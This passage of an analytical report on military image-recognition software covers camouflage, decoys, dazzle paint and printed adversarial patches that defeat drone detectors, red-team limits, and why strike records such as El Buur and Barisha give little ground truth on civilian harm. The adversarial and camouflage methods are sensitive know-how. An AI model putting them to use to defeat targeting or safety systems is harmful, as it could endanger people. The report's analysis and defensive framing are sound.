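| With camouflage added by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With camouflage added by a specially adapted Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

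Camouflage lowered the first detector's score by about 30 points. Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the difficulty was identifying which vehicle it was. The test is therefore better evidence about wrong labels than about missed targets, and it doesn't estimate how often a drone would miss a howitzer under camouflage netting from high up. All 15 classes are military, so the test can't show whether camouflage makes software confuse military and civilian vehicles. But it can show confusion between opposing sides' tanks, because the classes include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which are used on opposite sides in Ukraine.

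To recover the lost performance, Stein and colleagues used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. Qwen's images raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The best gain for multi-spectral covers was 4.4 points, from a different set-up in which the researchers first adapted Qwen to real examples of such covers and then used artificial images for half of the training mixture. That set-up did worse than plain Qwen on camouflage as a whole, so no single detector achieved all three gains.

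The 4.4 points are also the least certain. Each score is the average of three training runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.6 points before the change and 1.4 after. Plain black bars alone raised the overall score by almost six points, which suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from practice on half-hidden vehicles.

The best overall result on camouflaged vehicles was almost 18 points below the same detector's score on uncovered ones, even though the researchers had known which covers to expect. A developer who has to guess what the enemy will use next may guess badly. Unconvincing artificial camouflage didn't help. Unadapted Qwen drew poor multi-spectral covers, and the score on real ones fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though this drop too is close to the variation between runs.

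Camouflage can endanger civilians even when it hides only military vehicles. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, the software's precision was 32%. If camouflage cuts its sensitivity from 95% to 60%, the software flags 60 military vehicles and still flags 198 civilian ones, so precision falls to 23%. An army might lower the software's detection threshold to compensate. If that restored sensitivity to 95% but doubled the false-alarm rate, the software would flag 396 civilian vehicles.

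### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys matter more than they did because drones now watch the front so closely that large equipment is difficult to hide, according to Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Telegraph*, cites his view and reports that the newspaper's journalists found inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems for sale on Chinese and Russian websites. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars.

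One Chinese manufacturer advertises decoys that imitate the heat and radio signature of real equipment as well as its shape, but Militarnyi cites no test of this claim. Russia has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under a customs code that decoy makers use, but the code also covers sports and camping equipment, so the size of the decoy trade is uncertain. Ukraine builds decoys too, often out of wood.

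A decoy may work best when it is easy to find. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops left in plain view near real ones they had hidden much better. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports the same tactic with mannequins.

Software that labels a good dummy "launcher" has done what its developers trained it to do, since the dummy looks like a launcher. A high benchmark score does not rule out this mistake. If the enemy puts out three convincing dummies for every real launcher, at most a quarter of the objects the software flags will be real launchers. Adding sensors helps only until the dummies imitate the signals those sensors detect. Watching for longer may help more, because crews move and resupply real launchers. A strike on a dummy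 can also kill people if the dummy stands in a village.

The cost that decoys impose on a defender is clearest in air defence. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites press reports that unarmed drones made up half of the swarms Russia launched at Ukraine. These decoys carry a device that makes them look much like armed Shahed drones on radar, and they cost under $10,000 each. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

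Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their success. But he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and expects that software trained on confirmed fakes will learn to recognise them. None of these reports gives the number of strikes that decoys drew, or compares how often software and people mistook them for real targets.

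### Stripes, tyres and printed patterns

Some countermeasures against machine recognition make a vehicle easier for people to see. In the spring of 2026, photographs appeared of Russian lorries with white stripes or leaf shapes painted over their dark green paint and tyres. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares them with the "dazzle" patterns that the British navy painted on ships in the First World War. A program may fail to recognise the painted lorries because they look unlike those in its training images.

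Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any one design has a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of it. The Russians can then change the paint. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the camouflage's effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera.

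Newdick says nobody yet knows how well the paint works. He adds that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

From about August 2023, Russian crews laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored picture. She said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She gave no error rates, and her remark does not show that any missile missed a bomber because of the tyres.

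Laboratory researchers study a more deliberate form of deception, in which a computer searches for the pattern that most reduces a particular network's confidence. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed such patterns, placed them with real cars and filmed the cars from above. They then divided the detector's confidence with the pattern by its confidence without it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reprint the results, which range from about 0.2 (a four-fifths drop in confidence) to about 0.75, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern.

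The effect survives printing and daylight, but unevenly. The placement that worked best on a screen was not the one that worked best outdoors. Lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed car, because a program whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 still flags the car if its threshold is 0.4.

Woo and Lee's on-screen tests also suggest that part of the loss in detection comes from putting anything unfamiliar in the picture, which would help to explain why crude measures such as tyres might work. Their detector scored 56.2 mAP on unaltered pictures and between 6.0 and 10.9 with designed patterns. A random, unoptimised pattern of the same size and position lowered the score to between 20.0 and 39.7, which is 37% to 72% of the drop that designed patterns caused. Woo and Lee credit the design for most of the damage, and the confidence figures are stronger evidence for this, since designed patterns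 cut confidence by 67% to 86% and random ones by 16% to 29%. The detector was YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, and the outdoor tests used three cars, so neither set of figures is an estimate for a current military system.

Radar is harder to deceive discreetly. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) explains that radar images contain sparse information, so an alteration strong enough to mislead a recogniser is often strong enough for a person to notice. It treats this as the central difficulty of the field. Research has moved on from altering images to modelling physical objects that would change the radar echo, but according to *SAIPAS* (2025) that work has taken place in simulation.

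Defences are also improving. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a car detector on images with the background blacked out and part of each car covered by random patches. Similar training is the remedy for networks that recognise a tank by the grass around it. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary images, and on attacked images it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Tests with printed patterns confirmed the gain.

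### When people are the ones deceived

None of this shows that people see through deception better than machines do. The original dazzle paint was meant to mislead people looking through periscopes, and Serbian decoys drew strikes from aircrews over Kosovo in 1999. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the drones on the battlefield remotely, so a dummy launcher there usually has to fool a person.

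Maurin describes deceiving the Russians by radio in January 2025. Knowing that they were listening, he called his command post for help and pretended to be in a trench. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, so the Ukrainians knew that the enemy held the trench. No recognition program would have prevented the Russians' mistake, because they were responding to a false message.

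People and machines seem to have different weaknesses. Newdick points out that stripes are worth painting only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, and that infrared sensors may be unaffected by them. An enemy who has to fool software, a thermal camera and a person has fewer options. This is a reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person looks at more than what the software flags, since otherwise they will never see a lorry that it missed.

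Few studies have tested people and software on the same camouflaged scenes. Weber's 2005 experiment used the same difficult infrared images for both, but studied natural surroundings more than deliberate hiding. More recent work concerns animals. In *SeamCam* (2026), 94 people chose the better-camouflaged animal from pairs of photographs, and researchers checked whether software measures made the same choices. The researchers treated the majority's choice as correct, so the test could not show software outperforming people.

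*Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) presents software that searches for hidden animals and shows examples of its failures. In one picture, the software focuses on a striped object and misses the real animal. The paper gives no human score for its examples. Claims that either machines or people are better at finding camouflaged targets therefore lack a direct test on military scenes.

### What a red team can bound

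A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before an enemy does. Suppose one tries 20 kinds of cover on an army's own tanks, and the most effective one cuts the software's sensitivity to 50%. The army then knows that an enemy can reduce sensitivity at least that far, but not how much further an untested cover could reduce it. Repeating the trial with more tanks would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not answer that question.

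Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no alteration of a specified kind will defeat them, but the proof doesn't cover other alterations an enemy might use. Wang and colleagues say that such proofs are rare for software that finds objects in images, and that one of these defences fails against several patterns or a large one.

Test results also depend on how much the red team knows. Wang and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who did not know about the defence and others who could study the trained software. The second test is safer to rely on for weapons that crash behind enemy lines, because the other side may recover a copy of the software.

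A red team should count false alarms as well as misses. Retraining a program to recognise striped lorries could make it flag a delivery van with bold advertising, and a test that used only military vehicles would not reveal this. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a worse possibility he raised. False data could lead a reconnaissance drone to report that an area probably contains no civilians, and soldiers acting on the report might have no time to check it. They can at least watch for errors that testing has already exposed.

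Red teams can also measure how long developers take to restore the software's accuracy after each new trick. That time may be a better guide to how the army will fare against the next trick than any single error rate, because it depends less on which trick the enemy picks. Until the repair is finished, the army has to decide whether to keep using the software without knowing its error rate.

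## Why combat rarely shows who was struck

An army that cannot predict how its software will handle the enemy's next trick might hope to learn the error rate from its own strikes. It would need ground truth, an independent record of what each person or object really was. The makers of the MSTAR dataset had that record because they parked the vehicles themselves. After a strike, somebody has to reconstruct the record, usually from far away and often from the same images that led to the attack.

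### The record of one strike

On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike hit a pickup near El Buur, a town in central Somalia. The Intercept's *Civilian Harm* (2023) reconstructs the strike from the Pentagon's investigation and interviews with the victims' family.

A Special Operations task force watched live video of the truck and noted when each "adult male" got in or out. Its members argued about whether there were four or five passengers. After a missile hit the truck, they saw what they thought was one survivor running away and fired again. It was two people, Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. When the task force reviewed the footage later, it recognised a woman and a child, and its most experienced analyst counted six people in all. Three Somali government sources said there had been seven. The investigator mainly blamed haste and noted that some of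 the team had never analysed such video before. More time would have helped the team tell a woman from a man, but video cannot show whom a man works for.

After a strike, the military makes a battle damage assessment, its own judgement of what it hit and with what effect. Commanders mainly want to know whether they have to strike again, so assessors tend to assume that the target was what the planners thought it was. The day after the El Buur strike, US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. Somali news outlets immediately contradicted this. AFRICOM did not admit the deaths of the woman and child until 2019.

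Someone also has to decide whether each of the dead was a fighter or a civilian. Somali officials said that the driver headed the local police of al-Shabab, the militant group that governed the area, and that another passenger collected taxes for it. They were unsure whether a poet and a community elder were members or, like most residents, just had to deal with the group. They described the fifth man as a student going home for the school break. AFRICOM has since acknowledged a third civilian death, a teenage boy it has not named, who may be this student.

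If seven people died, the share of them who were targets depends on who counts as one. The first announcement described everyone killed as a terrorist, which implies 100%. AFRICOM now accepts that three were civilians, which leaves four targets, or 57%. If the poet and the elder were also ordinary residents, the share falls to 29%, and the Red Cross's narrow view of membership might exclude the tax collector too.

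The rules for assigning status can decide such cases before anyone examines them. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that military-age men counted as legitimate targets if analysts saw them with suspected al-Shabab members in areas thought to support the group. AFRICOM disputed this. But the same article quotes an internal AFRICOM document on an August 2018 strike that the command had said killed four terrorists. According to the document, only two of the men appeared to be armed, and "circumstantial factors" linked three of them to al-Shabab. It gives no reason for counting the fourth as a terrorist. Amnesty International interviewed seven people, including witnesses, and concluded that three of the dead, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians.

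Relatives, local journalists and human rights groups can supply names and occupations, which the drone can't. Their reports also have gaps, because al-Shabab often forces the local phone company to suspend service, and witnesses may fear the group or sympathise with it. When Amnesty sent AFRICOM its findings on the August strike, AFRICOM's reply covered only a report from a Somali website that the command considers friendly to al-Shabab.

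Finally, reviewers decide whether American forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians. This rule is reasonable for a single case but can make the total across many cases misleading. Suppose the evidence in each of ten reports makes civilian deaths 40% likely. Reviewers would reject all ten, although civilians would have died in four of them on average. At 60%, they would accept all ten, and on average four would be false. The total therefore depends heavily on how much evidence reviewers collect. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) cites a study of 228 American military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Investigators had inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. AFRICOM had assessed 37 reports from Somalia and Libya without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Its spokesman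 said that it lacked access to al-Shabab strongholds and had other ways to assess the claims.

### Circular labels

A label is circular when an army uses the same judgement to choose a target and to decide whether the strike was correct. Suppose the army treats every man who travels with a suspected militant as a militant. Its crews kill 50 people, of whom 30 are militants, 12 are civilian men and 8 are women and children. The army will record 42 militants and 8 civilians, so 84% of the dead will appear to be legitimate targets when the true share is 60%. A reviewer who watches the video again and applies the same rule will find only the mistakes that conflict with it, such as when a person's height or clothes suggest a child or a woman.

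The problem gets worse when an army uses these records to test software. A program that copied the crews' rule would agree with the records on all 50 people and score 100%. A better program that recognised the 12 men as civilians would disagree with the records 12 times and score 76%. The army would conclude the worse program was more accurate, and if it trained its next program on the same records, that program would learn the crews' mistake.

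Israeli sources have described circular labelling in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an intelligence source who accompanied forces on the ground said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Unarmed people are not necessarily civilians, but for nearly all of them the soldiers could not have based the label on seeing a weapon. The sample check behind Lavender's 90% may have been circular too.

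### What 40 checked strikes can show

Even honest and independent checks usually cover only some of the strikes. Suppose again that software on a drone flags 293 of 10,000 vehicles, but this time nobody knows how many of them are military. The army strikes 100 of the flagged vehicles. Investigators manage to identify 40 of those and find that 36 were military. The army reports 90% accuracy.

The other 60 strikes could all have been correct, which would make 96 correct strikes out of 100. They could also all have been wrong, which would leave 36. The evidence therefore places the true figure anywhere between 36% and 96%. In general, if investigators check a share *v* of the strikes and find a share *a* of those correct, then

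lowest possible accuracy = *v* × *a*

highest possible accuracy = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *v*, the share of strikes that nobody checked. Here it is 60 points, and it would be the same if all 40 checked strikes had been correct. The floor of 36% also assumes that the checks were right. If six of the 36 vehicles counted as military only because of a circular label, the floor falls to 30%.

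If the investigators had picked the 40 strikes at random, the true figure would probably be between roughly 80% and 95%. But armies mostly investigate strikes that drew a complaint or that they can easily examine. If complaints decide what they check, the 40 probably include more than their share of mistakes, and 90% is too low. If they check the strikes with the clearest video, 90% is probably too high, because crews make fewer mistakes when they can see well. An outsider who doesn't know how the army chose its cases can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

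The 90% figure also covers only the vehicles the army struck. The other 193 flagged vehicles might nearly all be civilian, which would put the software's precision far below 90%. The 9,707 vehicles it did not flag might include 5 military ones or 500, and the reported accuracy would be the same.

Comparing the software with people requires knowing who was struck in both cases, which combat rarely shows. The next table also covers 100 strikes, this time by hypothetical crews working without the software.

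| | Crews alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Checked | 50 | 40 |
| Checked and correct | 42 | 36 |
| Reported accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| Lowest possible accuracy | 42% | 36% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 92% | 96% |

The software's reported accuracy is 90%, six points higher than the crews' 84%. But the ranges of possible accuracy overlap from 42% to 92%, so the crews could be right 90% of the time and the software 45%, or the other way round. To be certain which is more accurate, investigators would need the lowest possible figure for one to be above the highest possible figure for the other. If the reported accuracies stayed the same, that would mean checking about 95 of every 100 strikes by the crews and by the software.

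+972 Magazine cites an investigation by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* into 200 people whom the army said one of its divisions had killed as terrorists. Only 10 could be confirmed as Hamas operatives. Because the other 190 may or may not have been operatives, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The investigation does show that the army announced all 200 without having the evidence for 190 of them.

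### How far the counts diverge

In 2020 Airwars, a British group that records the people killed in air strikes, with dates, places and, where possible, names, published a review of American operations in Somalia since 2007. It found 61 incidents in which American forces had allegedly harmed civilians. The Intercept reports that in 31 of these either AFRICOM had confirmed the harm or Airwars rated the claim "fair", meaning that at least two credible sources supported it and American forces had probably or certainly been active nearby. Airwars counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in those 31 incidents, while AFRICOM had acknowledged two deaths, those of the woman and child at El Buur.

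The difference is large enough to change any estimate of accuracy. Airwars also collected claims of up to 2,320 militants killed. If all those claims were true, civilians would make up less than 0.1% of the dead by AFRICOM's count and up to nearly 6% by Airwars's. Both percentages would be too low if some of the supposed militants were civilians, as Amnesty's findings on the August 2018 strike suggest.

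Airwars' method can also err. Two local news reports may rely on the same witness, and reports may blame the United States for someone else's attack. American officials told the group that their forces had played no part in 21 of the events claimed for 2019. Still, AFRICOM's figure was less believable than Airwars'. AFRICOM had said that 110 strikes killed 800 terrorists and no other civilians, in places where al-Shabab's members live among the population, and its reviewers had not interviewed the witnesses.

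The dispute over Gaza concerns the number of dead fighters. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database that lists 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army had marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians, or 86% if only the fighters marked as certainly dead are counted.

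"At least" is too strong. The article's own sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom nobody identified by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the 8,900 entries are right, they are a minimum for dead fighters, which makes 83% a maximum for civilians among the 53,000. But the ministry's total is probably too low as well, and counting any civilians missing from it would raise the civilian share.

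An older Israeli database, kept by the army's Southern Command without names, had put the number of dead militants far higher, at about 17,000, which would mean that about 68% of the 53,000 dead were civilians. Intelligence sources told the journalists that this number relied on reports from commanders in the field, and one called the command's figures "tall tales". The list of names deserves more trust because each death marked as certain is linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The army first sent the journalists a statement that did not dispute their findings. Three weeks later it said that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect its data, but gave no other figures.

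Neither side's figure measures how often targets were misidentified. The same journalists reported that the army had authorised strikes that would kill up to 20 civilians for one junior militant. Such a strike could hit a correctly identified militant and still kill 20 civilians, while a strike on a wrongly identified man walking alone might kill only him. The civilian share of the dead includes both bystanders and people mistaken for militants, and an army would need records of each strike to separate them.

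### The van at Barisha

One strike in which recognition software reportedly played a role is extensively documented. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near Barisha in north-western Syria, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, was hiding. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the project's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

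Helicopter fire killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and wounded a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Surgeons later amputated part of Barakat's right arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the men had shown hostile intent by driving their van towards his troops.

The American public broadcaster NPR sued to obtain the military's June 2020 review of the case and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Troops watched the van drive 165 metres towards them, and an aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The reviewers concluded that the men had posed a threat because they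 did not heed the warning.

Several pieces of evidence that had seemed to support the strike turned out to be false or could not be confirmed in the review. A pilot had seen "secondary explosions" after the missile's own and took them to mean that the van carried weapons, but the reviewers could not establish what they were. The military had wrongly made the same inference about the car it struck in Kabul in 2021. An early report that someone had fired from the van was false.

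The reviewers did not contact Barakat, and nothing indicates that anyone visited the site. An analyst recommended a short secret annex with whatever intelligence showed that the men were combatants, but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The reviewers also faulted the outside evidence because its photographs had no metadata, which records when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that social media companies strip metadata automatically. Its author works for Airwars, which had supplied some of the evidence, and found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier military requests for information.

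Central Command judged the claim not credible. After NPR's reports, it opened another review to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. In 2024 it told NPR that the review was nearly finished, but Shabibi reports that Central Command had not released the result by November 2026.

Maven did better than people at detection that night, because it found a vehicle they had overlooked. Whether it found a lawful target depends on who the three men were. The evidence for Barakat's account includes receipts for olives he had taken to a press in the days before, while the military has produced nothing against the men beyond what its troops inferred in the dark. Misidentification is therefore the likelier explanation, but the people on the scene would have made that mistake, since the software's reported role was to detect the van. No one can know what would have happened without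 the alert. The men might have driven home unnoticed, or the troops might have seen the van later, at closer range, and fired anyway.

Stories in which software sees what people miss are also a selected sample. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes in its review of Manson's book an earlier raid in which an algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. More than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong.

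### Which strikes investigators can reconstruct

Investigators can recover much of the truth about some strikes. The clearest cases are on ground that friendly forces control or can reach. In January 2018 American forces killed eight civilians and injured 14 in a ground operation with air support in the Iraqi town of Al Baghdadi. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, investigators had visited the site, interviewed witnesses and compared what they learned with imagery and intelligence. (The Pentagon began to use the name Department of War in September 2025.)

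It is also easier to establish who was struck when a strike hits a well-known place and kills many people. During the American air campaign of 2025 against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen, a strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians according to the official count and at least 84 according to Airwars. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) says that most of them worked at the port, so their families and colleagues would have known they were there. The two counts are not fully independent, because Airwars had referred the case to the military, and the reviewers used public reports as well as their own intelligence and imagery. They did not visit the port or interview witnesses.

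The counts for the whole campaign differ much more. The official count is 153 civilians killed in three incidents, while Airwars counts at least 224 killed in 30 or more. In February 2026, officials were still assessing 15 other incidents. Clerical errors can also affect the counts. For a strike near Saada, the official report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured.

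Full-motion video can settle how many people were present and, if it is sharp enough, whether they included women or children. It can do this years later if the army has kept the footage. In 2025 AFRICOM reopened the El Buur case after civil society groups sent it new information. Its staff examined the footage with new methods and did more interviews, which led the command to accept the death of the teenage boy. Video works even better for equipment, since a burnt-out tank is recognisable in a photograph and a broken decoy shows its wood or rubber. An army fighting another regular army could therefore check many of its software's vehicle labels, provided it did not select the wrecks for their clarity.

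The hardest cases are strikes on adult men without uniforms in territory the attacker cannot enter. Video rarely settles their status, witnesses are difficult to reach, and the army's files may contain only the suspicion that led to the strike. Many American strikes in Somalia are of this kind. Fighters are also hardest to tell from civilians in these strikes, so an accuracy figure based on the strikes that investigators can reconstruct will tend to leave out the ones where people and machines are most likely to make mistakes.

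Better records would help show who was struck, and the Pentagon had been building a data platform for civilian harm that was due to start in October 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the platform's funding had ended and that many of the staff working on civilian harm had left or been reassigned. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day the findings became public, the American commander in the war with Iran said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

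## Performance figures from makers and armed forces

Most published figures on weapon performance come from trials or from crews' own reports, not from strikes that investigators have reconstructed. A company or a military unit decides which attempts to count and what to call a success, then publishes one percentage.

Suppose a company launches 100 guided drones at a parked truck on a test range. Jamming stops 25 of them from reaching the truck. Of the other 75, 60 land within five metres of it, and 45 of those hit it. The company can truthfully publish a success rate of 80% (60 out of 75), 60% (60 out of 100) or 45% (45 out of 100). Any of these rates would look better compared with the record of novice pilots than with that of experts.

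To interpret a performance figure, a reader needs to know what counted as a success, how many attempts the figure covers, who chose the conditions, what it was compared with, and who reported it. Published figures rarely include all of this.

### Maven's first trials

Project Maven's first public accuracy figures date from December 2017, when the programme was eight months old. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes trials on video from a small drone, the ScanEagle, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trials, after several updates.

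"Correctly 80% of the time" could mean the share of the software's labels that were correct (its precision) or the share of all the objects in view that it labelled correctly. Software that labels only half of the objects could score 80% on the first measure and 40% on the second. The article doesn't specify which was meant, how many objects there were or who scored the answers.

According to the article, the team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the trial area had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. Analysts corrected the software's mistakes, and the team revised it six times in about eight days. The 80% figure therefore applies to software that engineers had spent a week adapting to one place. It shows how fast they could adapt the software, but it is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, and Maven's accuracy later collapsed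 in the Philippines and Ukraine. The article gives no score for analysts watching the same video.

Soon afterward, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80% figure as an "accuracy rate" without mentioning the 60% starting point or the unfamiliar terrain.

### Booz Allen's 90%

Armies often have few radar images of an enemy's newest weapons, so developers try to train software on simulated images. Booz Allen's *Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data* is the American consulting firm's own account of such a project, which it began for the US Air Force in June 2021. The team simulated 120 images of each target, one for every three degrees of the compass, and added real images from the MSTAR dataset. Networks trained on this data identified five classes of ground target with "greater than 90% accuracy".

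Booz Allen doesn't disclose whether the test images were real or simulated, or how often the software would have mistaken some other vehicle for one of the five. Networks trained on real images score about 99% on MSTAR's ten types, so a score just above 90% on five types is not impressive in itself. The small number of training images the team needed is more interesting, but a reader would need the same network's score without the simulated images to judge how much they helped. The team tried various mixtures of real and simulated data, but the firm published only one figure.

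### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figure from the war in Ukraine is for small drones that pilots fly into their targets by video link. In March 2025 CSIS reported that software which steers the drone on its final approach raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. People from several military organisations and companies told CSIS the numbers were right. CSIS gives no count of flights, and some of the companies it interviewed make such software.

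The gain is plausible because the software removes many of the failures that came with steering by hand. Pilots sometimes had to steer with a signal delay of two or three seconds, and a jammer near the target or a hill in the way could cut the link. Now the pilot finds a target on the screen, confirms it and switches on the software, which tracks the target and flies the drone into it. The pilot still chooses the target, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise lists identifying images and locking onto a target as separate tasks.

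A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the chosen target. Suppose pilots lock onto 100 vehicles, 90 of them military and 10 civilian ones that the pilots mistook for military. The table shows the average results.

| Hit rate | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 10% |

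The hit rate rises fivefold, but one strike in ten still hits a civilian vehicle. If the army launches as many drones as before, it hits five times as many civilian vehicles. If it stops once it has destroyed the same number of military vehicles as before, civilian losses from mistaken targets stay the same. Better steering might also spare people whom a stray drone would have hit, but CSIS gives no figures for where drones land when they miss.

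The word "precision" can cause the same confusion. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit with a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. This is a distance, not the share of flagged objects that are targets. The kit's software can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. Armies do use civilian cars, but a direct hit on one would count as a success by this measure whoever was inside.

CSIS counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so a strike on a tank may count without destroying it. The improvement also depends on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots manage 30% to 50%. Compared with those pilots, the software multiplies success by 1.4 to 2.7, rather than the three to four in CSIS's headline figure. The figures are also early, and the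 first units to get drones with AI features may not have been typical. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of these drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones.

Breaking Defense (2025) combined this estimate with Ukraine's wish to put AI guidance on half of the drones it bought that year, and arrived at "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones in a fleet become three or four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. The rest of the twelvefold gain would have to come from something else, such as a larger fleet.

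Ukraine's defence ministry says its software detects 70% of enemy targets. CSIS's similar figure is a hit rate, which measures something different, so the resemblance is a coincidence and neither number is evidence for the other.

### Speed and staffing in place of accuracy

Most public figures for Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform, measure how fast it works and how few people it needs. Probasco reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS and CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, both quote this comparison, but they rely on that study and are not independent evidence for it.

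The study compares a corps in exercises, which ended with firing at practice targets, with a 2003 cell that was hunting real enemies who were trying to hide. "Performance" here also seems to mean efficiency, since Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The study gives no number of wrong targets for either cell.

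Other figures also measure speed or volume. An Army general told C4ISRNET in 2024 that troops could now complete a "target pass" in under a minute. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces fighting Iran, said that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, though people would always make the final decisions. The best-known figure, more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of that war, is a count of strikes that may well include the one on the school in Minab.

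Speed is easier to report than accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires finding out what each target was. Speed also has military value, and it need not make targeting less careful. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, they could finish 33 times faster without doing less analysis, or use the freed time to check each target more thoroughly. Probasco adds that the old manual process had many opportunities for error, which a single system could remove.

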